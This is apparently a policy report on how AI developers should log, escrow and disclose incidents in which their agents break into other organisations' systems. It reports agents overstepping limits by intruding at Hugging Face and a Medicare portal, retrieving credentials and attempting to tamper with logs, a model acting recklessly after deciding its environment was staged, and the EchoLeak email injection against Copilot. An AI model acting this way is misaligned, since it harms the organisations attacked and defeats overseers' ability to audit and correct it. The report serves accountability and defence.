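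OpenAI has accused the publishers of trying to "rewrite history" and says it spent "hundreds of hours and millions of dollars" gathering evidence, according to MLex's *OpenAI says news outlets’ sanctions motion seeks to ‘rewrite history’* (2026). The court does not appear to have ruled on the publishers' sanctions motion. In early November, the publishers were still waiting for a ruling on whether the judge would decide the case without a trial, according to Rijo's *OpenAI quotes 20 briefs, US government included, against New York Times* (2026).

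A Merkle root could have prevented the argument about replacements. If OpenAI had deposited a root covering all its logs before anyone chose the sample, the court could have picked 20 million positions at random. For each position, OpenAI would have had to produce the original conversation or admit that it no longer had it, because a replacement would not have matched the root.

Random sampling suits the publishers' question, but an incident investigator needs to search the whole collection because even a large sample can miss a small number of agents.

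### Privacy, trade secrets, cost and theft

The privacy problem is smaller for a developer's own tests than for ChatGPT, because most test runs contain no user conversations. Test runs may still contain personal data that an agent stole, and customers' runs can contain almost anything. Escrow could sensibly start with internal tests, which produced most of the incidents of 2026. If the developer later has to delete something, *aiAuthZ* shows how to erase an entry's encrypted contents while keeping its place in the chain, so the log would still show that the entry had existed.

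Developers also have legitimate reasons to keep their methods secret. Transcripts can reveal how a company trains and tests its models, and competitors could use the chain of thought to train their own. An affected party usually needs the commands and results more than the reasoning, so limiting its access to those protects most of these secrets without hindering the investigation much. The investigator would handle questions about motive.

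Storage should be affordable. Dai and colleagues' ledger took up 2.78 times as much space as the records it checked, largely because two harnesses rewrote their whole file at every step. If a developer kept the 481 million transcripts that Anthropic searched, at an average of 10 megabytes each, plus a ledger 2.78 times as large, the total would be about 18 petabytes. At $20 per terabyte per month, that would cost around $360,000 a month. Staff time is probably the larger expense, since people have to handle requests, remove private information and argue about scope.

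The risk of theft is harder to dismiss. A single store containing the transcripts of several AI companies would hold working attacks, unpatched vulnerabilities and stolen credentials, and any capable intelligence agency would want it. Encrypting each run with its own key limits the damage if one key is stolen. Companies could also use several stores.

A cheaper alternative is to deposit only the hashes and leave the transcripts with the developer. Outsiders could then detect later changes and deletions, but couldn't recover deleted material. The best compromise is probably to deposit hashes for every run and full contents only for the riskiest ones, such as hacking tests and runs of unreleased models with access to tools.

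### What is in use

The cryptography for detecting tampering with logs is mature. Certificate Transparency, a system of public certificate logs, already uses Merkle trees for billions of certificates, according to *Right to History* (2026). Agent software is far behind. Dai and colleagues examined 16 agent frameworks and found none that kept a record an outsider could check without trusting the software that wrote it. Three had an append-only log, and one of those added a checksum. They also point to Dapr, a toolkit for running distributed software, which added tamper detection for workflow histories in June 2026 but leaves it off by default.

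Model providers' stored copies of calls are the most useful second record available now. Dai and colleagues retrieved a provider's copies of 708 calls, and all matched the outside ledger exactly. Such copies could help check a customer's account of what its agent did. They would help much less in a case like the Hugging Face attack, because OpenAI both provided the model and ran the agents.

*An Architecture for Trustworthy and Transparent Digital Supply Chains* (Birkholz, Delignat-Lavaud and colleagues, 2026) describes a system called SCITT. The Internet Engineering Task Force, which sets technical standards for the internet, published this architecture as a standard in June 2026. An organisation signs a statement and registers it with a service that keeps an append-only log, and the service returns a signed receipt. A developer could register a transcript's hash or its encrypted contents.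 The standard covers software supply chains and doesn't define what an agent log should contain. The programming interface for these services, described in *Supply Chain Integrity, Transparency, and Trust (SCITT) Reference APIs* (Birkholz, Geater and Delignat-Lavaud, 2026), was still a draft in May.

A separate IETF draft on agent identity would require tamper-evident audit records. Zhao notes that its minimum fields include the action an agent requested but not details such as the recipient of an email. An investigator could therefore learn that an agent had sent an email but not who received it. In September, an international standard on AI logging was at the final-draft stage, and a European one was awaiting approval.

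Attested execution could help show that the recorder was running the approved software. A chip measures the program when it starts and signs the result, which an outsider can compare with the measurement of the approved version. This would expose a modified recorder, but not an action taken through a channel it doesn't monitor. *Right to History*, a February 2026 paper, proposes a system that records agents' actions at the operating-system level in a Merkle tree. Its literature review found no earlier system that did this.

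## What a disclosure should contain

Without log escrow, an affected party usually has to start with the developer's notice, and it can check only those details that its own records could confirm or contradict.

Suppose the developer in the valve example tells the manufacturer that an agent "may have accessed non-public pricing information in March". The manufacturer's server received about 6.2 million requests that month, and that description doesn't narrow them down. The developer could instead write that the agent requested the 2019 price list at 14:03:07 UTC on 12 March, give or take two seconds, and received a file of 212,480 bytes. The manufacturer could check for that request within minutes. If it wasn't there, both sides would know they had a discrepancy to explain.

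### The fields and the questions they answer

| Field | Question it answers | What to include |
|---|---|---|
| Model and operator | Whose agent was it, and who gave it the task? | Exact model version; whether the developer or a customer ran it |
| Safeguards in force | Could the public product do the same thing? | Filters, monitors and network limits, and which were off |
| Times | Where in the logs should the recipient look? | Start and end in UTC, with the likely clock error |
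| Addresses and accounts | Which log entries belong to the agent? | Network addresses, ports, usernames and known relays |
| Actions and results | What did the agent read, take or change? | Tool calls aimed at the recipient, and what came back |
| Indicators of compromise | Did the agent reach anyone else? | File hashes, package names, hostnames |
| Search method | What might the developer have missed? | Records searched, filters used, share of planted examples found |
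| Gaps and redactions | What remains possible? | Missing periods, and a reason for each redaction |
| Confidence | Which claims are safe to act on? | A rating for each claim, with its basis |
| Preservation | Will the evidence survive? | What the developer has frozen, and what the recipient should copy |
| Contact | Who can answer questions? | A named person, a phone number and a way to verify both |

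Each claim in a notice needs its own confidence rating because notices usually mix what the developer read in a tool result with what it inferred. OpenAI's mistaken assurance about the Medicare credentials is an example. If OpenAI had not yet checked the server's settings for passwords, saying so would have given the agency a reason to replace them immediately.

The notice should begin with the preservation request, because the recipient's logs may be deleted within days. The request should ask the recipient to copy the affected machine's disk before repairing anything.

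### What investigators need to find the cause

*Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan, 2025) gives the most detailed proposal for what to record. It sorts the causes of an incident into system factors, such as training and the developer's standing instructions; contextual factors, such as the task and available tools; and cognitive errors, where the agent overlooks something, misunderstands it, chooses badly or carries out a step wrongly.

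Anthropic's Mythos 5 incident shows why an investigator would want records on all of these. Anthropic reported an error of understanding: the model took the year 2026 on the systems' clocks as proof that the environment was staged. There was also a contextual factor, because the prompt wrongly stated that the model had no internet access. Anthropic also concluded that the model was reckless, and training may have contributed to that. An investigator can find the first problem in the chain of thought and the second in the prompt and network settings, but only training records and further tests could explain the third.

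Ezell and colleagues distinguish what belongs in an incident report from what a developer should keep in case an investigator asks.

| Information | In the report | Kept for investigators |
|---|---|---|
| Activity logs | Redacted extracts | Every input and output, for the model and the software around it |
| System | Exact version and non-sensitive settings | Training details, a log of changes, secure access to the model |
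| Tools | What each tool is and what it lets the agent do | What the agent did with it, how it got access, and the tool's state before and after |

This list is good for finding out why an agent misbehaved. It is less useful for showing that a particular agent was involved, because nearly all the records come from the developer, its customer or the user. An affected party also needs addresses, hashes and clock error to connect those records with its own.

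Public notices rarely contain enough information to diagnose an incident. Ezell and colleagues tried to analyse EchoLeak, a 2025 flaw that let a malicious email make Microsoft's Copilot assistant leak confidential data. The public advisories described the leak but left out the information needed to explain why the model had followed the email's instructions. *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (2026) describes incident analysis in AI safety as "nascent" and notes that collecting reports does not by itself reduce risk.

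### Three versions, and when to send them

The affected party should get everything about its own systems, including exact times, the tool calls aimed at them and any credentials the agent retrieved. It doesn't need to know who else the agent attacked. The regulator should get the full transcripts of the relevant runs, the names of all affected parties and, if a customer directed the agent, the customer's identity.

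The public version can leave out names, working commands and personal data, but it should include the model, the dates, the safeguards, the search method and as many indicators as the developer can safely publish. Indicators are especially important here because only the public version will reach an organisation the developer failed to identify.

Giving each claim the same number in all three versions would make contradictions easier to spot. If claim 7 in the affected party's version is that the agent took no credentials, claim 7 in the public version should match. Readers could not compare OpenAI's two statements about the Medicare credentials until ministers released the email.

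A reasonable timetable would be:

| Step | Deadline |
|---|---|
| First notice to the affected party | 24 hours after the developer identifies it |
| First report to the regulator | 72 hours |
| Updates to both | Weekly, until the developer has filled in or explained every field |
| Public version | When the owner has fixed the weakness, or after 14 days without the technique |
| Correction that changes what the recipient should do | 24 hours |
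| Other corrections | One week, with the old wording still visible |

The first notice needs only the time, the system, the preservation request and a contact. The developer should keep trying until somebody confirms receipt. Some early notices will be wrong, and a false alarm might waste a day of the recipient's time, but the recipient can lose logs that nobody can recreate if the notice comes late.

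Companies also need to decide beforehand what counts as an incident. Otherwise, the developer sets the threshold while it is deciding whether to report itself. Smalley and Greig report, for example, that OpenAI applied its own criterion to its agents' activity at the Australian health institute. *A proposal for an incident regime that tracks and counters threats* (2025) makes defining an incident the first phase of a system modelled on those in aviation, nuclear power and sensitive biological research.

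Corrections should name the statement they replace. Anthropic's July notice ends with a dated note explaining that the company corrected the name of the test in OpenAI's incident on 3 August. The error was trivial, but the note is a good model for correcting more serious errors.

### Grading three notices

The grades below reflect what each author could have known when it wrote. Hugging Face and Anthropic wrote for the public, so they had more reason to withhold details than OpenAI did when it wrote to the agency its model had attacked.

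| Field | Hugging Face, 16 July | Anthropic, 30 July | OpenAI's email, 10 September |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model and operator | Good: admitted that it did not know the model | Good: named two models and described a third | Poor: "An OpenAI model" |
| Safeguards | Not gradable: could not know | Good: explained which were off | Poor: none reported |
| Times | Poor: "over a weekend" | Poor: only the month of the earliest incidents | Poor: none reported |
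| Addresses and accounts | Poor: none | Poor: none | Partial: a web page and a data report |
| Actions | Good: route in and spread | Good: step by step for each incident | Partial: files read and written, but no credentials |
| Indicators | Poor: extracted but not published | Partial: shared with PyPI | Poor: none reported |
| Search method | Partial: AI analysis of 17,000 events | Partial: 141,006 runs, no miss rate | Poor: "our review" |
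| Gaps | Good: still checking customer data | Good: one organisation not reached, transcripts withheld | Poor: none reported |
| Confidence | Partial: some claims hedged | Partial: cautious about comparing models, not about their beliefs | Poor: "no evidence", with no account of the search |
| Preservation | Poor: rebuilt machines, no mention of copies | Partial: planned to give METR all transcripts | Poor: no request reported |
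| Contact | Good: a security address | Poor: none for organisations it had missed | Good: offered a briefing and evidence |

Hugging Face published within days of detecting the intrusion, so it deserves credit for describing how the intruder got in and for admitting what it didn't know. It could have given exact times, since it had a log of the events. Withholding the indicators may have done more harm than leaving out the times. If Hugging Face had the hostname of OpenAI's package server by 16 July, contacting the server's owner could have alerted OpenAI up to three days before OpenAI's own monitoring did.

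Anthropic's notice is the best of the three, and it came out only a week after the company began its review. It is particularly useful in explaining that the models lacked the filters and monitoring of the released products but had their normal safety training. Its main fault was presenting claims about what the models believed as fact. Anthropic could not have known the results of its later experiments in July, but it knew that its evidence was what the models had written. It could have reported that Mythos 5 "wrote that" the internet was simulated.

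OpenAI's email is much weaker, though OpenAI had at least four weeks to prepare it. Landymore (2026), in *Here's the Email You Get When an OpenAI Model Hacks Your Organization*, quotes most of the message, which opens by notifying the agency of "a security vulnerability". A reader could easily mistake that for a routine tip about a flaw, when an intruder had already used it. Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI agent, Medicare portal, and a late email* (2026) reports that the email also named the affected page and a report in CSV format, which would have helped staff find the right part of the site. OpenAI's offer of supporting evidence was also valuable.

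OpenAI said the delay was due to its wish to give a full account, but the email was only five paragraphs long. The public statement of 28 September, reproduced at length in *OpenAI promises to do better after Australian breaches* (Gibson, 2026), is much closer to what the agency needed. It describes the task, the missing safeguards and the material that models retrieved from each of four agencies. For example, it explains that the New South Wales crime statistics bureau's public mapping tool itself supplied the credentials for the model's requests, and that the system returned job records and logs as well as settings.

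### What the law requires

| Rule | In force | Who gets the report | How soon | Duty to keep logs | Affected party's right to logs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, most powerful general-purpose models | August 2025; enforcement from August 2026 | EU AI Office, sometimes national authorities | Without undue delay; 2–15 days under a voluntary code | Incident records for five years under the code | None |
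| EU AI Act, high-risk systems | December 2027 at the earliest | National authorities | Usually 15 days, less for the worst cases | At least six months | None |
| California's SB 53 | January 2026 | Office of Emergency Services | 15 days; 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger | None for agent logs | None |
| New York's RAISE Act | January 2027 | State financial regulator | 72 hours | None apparent for agent logs | None apparent |
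| White House accord | Voluntary; signed September 2026 | Unclear | Unclear | Unclear | Unclear |
| Australia's Rapid Review | Proposal only | Undecided | Undecided | Undecided | Undecided |

None of the laws in the table appears to require a developer to notify the organisation whose systems its agent broke into. The reports they require go to governments, which might not pass the information on.

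California's SB 53 also has a very high threshold. It covers thefts of model weights and losses of control that cause death or injury, harm from a catastrophic risk, and some cases in which a model deceives its developer to get around controls. LawAI's *Whistleblower Protections in SB 53* explains that a catastrophic risk means at least fifty deaths or a billion dollars in damage. *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks* (Pho, 2026) reports that the law did not apply to OpenAI's intrusion at Hugging Face. The agents' attempts to tamper with logs come closest to the deception category, but that category also requires evidence of materially increased catastrophic risk. OpenAI had opposed SB 53 but asked California to strengthen it after the attack, according to *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack* (Constantin, 2026).

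An affected party could not easily see a Californian report even if a developer filed one. CalMatters (2025) reports that these filings cannot be obtained through public records requests. The statute (text at Counsel Stack) lets officials share them with the legislature, the governor, the federal government and state agencies, but does not mention affected parties. The state's first annual summary is due on 1 January 2027, according to California Agency Reports' *Report Section 22757.13 of the Business and Professions Code*. *What SB 53, California’s new AI law, does* notes that these summaries will be anonymised and aggregated, so an affected company probably won't recognise its own case.

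LawAI also notes that SB 53 does not protect outside evaluation providers from retaliation if they report a danger. A firm in Irregular's position could therefore lose a client by reporting an intrusion the client would prefer to keep quiet.

New York's deadline will be shorter when the RAISE Act takes effect in January, but it won't help an organisation that nobody notifies. Illinois has also enacted a frontier AI law that covers incident reporting, according to AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026).

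In Europe, the voluntary code for general-purpose models gives developers five days to report serious cybersecurity breaches. It is less clear how far the EU AI Act covers models that a company uses only internally, which matters because unreleased models caused much of the damage in 2026.

EU data protection law generally gives an organisation 72 hours from learning of a personal data breach to tell its regulator, unless the breach is unlikely to put anyone at risk. A vague notice from a developer could start the 72 hours without giving the affected organisation enough detail to work out what the agent took. The organisation can send its regulator details in stages, but it still depends on the developer for them, and the developer may have 15 days to file its own report.

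For now, suing is the most realistic way to make a developer hand over logs. A new EU product liability directive, which applies to products sold after 9 December 2026, will let courts order companies to disclose evidence if a claim is plausible. Only individuals can claim under it, so it wouldn't have helped Hugging Face.

An auditor working under the White House accord might find an incident that a company missed, but a pledge to hire auditors does not oblige anyone to notify the affected party.

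The Australian proposal could be broader than the American laws. PM&C recommended that the government consider mandatory reporting, with fixed deadlines, of "misaligned behaviour or agentic cyber incidents". That wording would cover the Medicare intrusion without requiring proof of fifty deaths. The proposal has no start date, according to EconoTimes, but Information Age reports that the government may introduce AI safety legislation in 2027. The most useful additions would be a duty to notify the affected party directly and a right for that party to obtain the tool calls aimed at its systems.

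### Objections to disclosing this much

Attack details could help other attackers, so the developer can send working commands to the affected party through an encrypted channel and leave them out of the public version. Hugging Face did something similar when it described the two weaknesses in general terms after closing them. But delaying public notice leaves other users of the same software exposed, so the developer should also tell the software's maker, as OpenAI did with JFrog. File hashes are safer to publish than code, but changing one character of a file changes its hash, and an agent can write new code for each target, so a published hash may not match the code used elsewhere.

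Privacy is a stronger objection when a customer runs the agent, because its transcripts may contain medical questions or company secrets. The affected party can make do with the tool calls aimed at its own systems, which should exclude most of that material. Ezell and colleagues suggest keeping complete logs for a limited period and extending it if an investigation begins. They note that in 2025 Anthropic stored inputs and outputs for 30 days by default, and for up to two years if it detected a violation. OpenAI recorded the Medicare intrusion about eight weeks after it happened. By then, under a 30-day limit, the transcript of a similar intrusion by a customer's agent could have been deleted unless somebody had flagged it in time. Some approved customers have agreements under which the developer normally stores nothing, so there would usually be no logs to disclose.

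Developers can protect trade secrets by redacting their prompts and training methods. SB 53 has a sensible rule for redactions in the safety documents that companies publish. A developer must describe and justify each redaction as far as it can, and keep the unredacted version for five years. Lawmakers could apply the same rule to incident notices and have an outside reader check a sample of the redactions. But the prompt and chain of thought are often both the most commercially sensitive records and the best evidence of whether a human directed the agent. An affected party that can't see them has to trust the regulator or an investigator on that question.

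A company's lawyers will also worry that a candid notice could become evidence against it. Ezell and colleagues observe that uncertainty about liability discourages full reporting. Lawmakers could make early notices less risky by barring courts from using the notice itself as evidence, while leaving the underlying logs available to anyone who sues. The US Cyber Incident Reporting for Critical Infrastructure Act of 2022 gives this kind of protection to reports that companies file under it.

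That protection wouldn't apply abroad, so what an American company wrote to an Australian agency could still be quoted in an Australian court. It also wouldn't remove the liability for the intrusion, which may be the developer's main reason to stay quiet. Fines for not disclosing an intrusion would help only if somebody eventually found out about it. Google, for example, confirmed the Gemini intrusions only after a newspaper had reported them.
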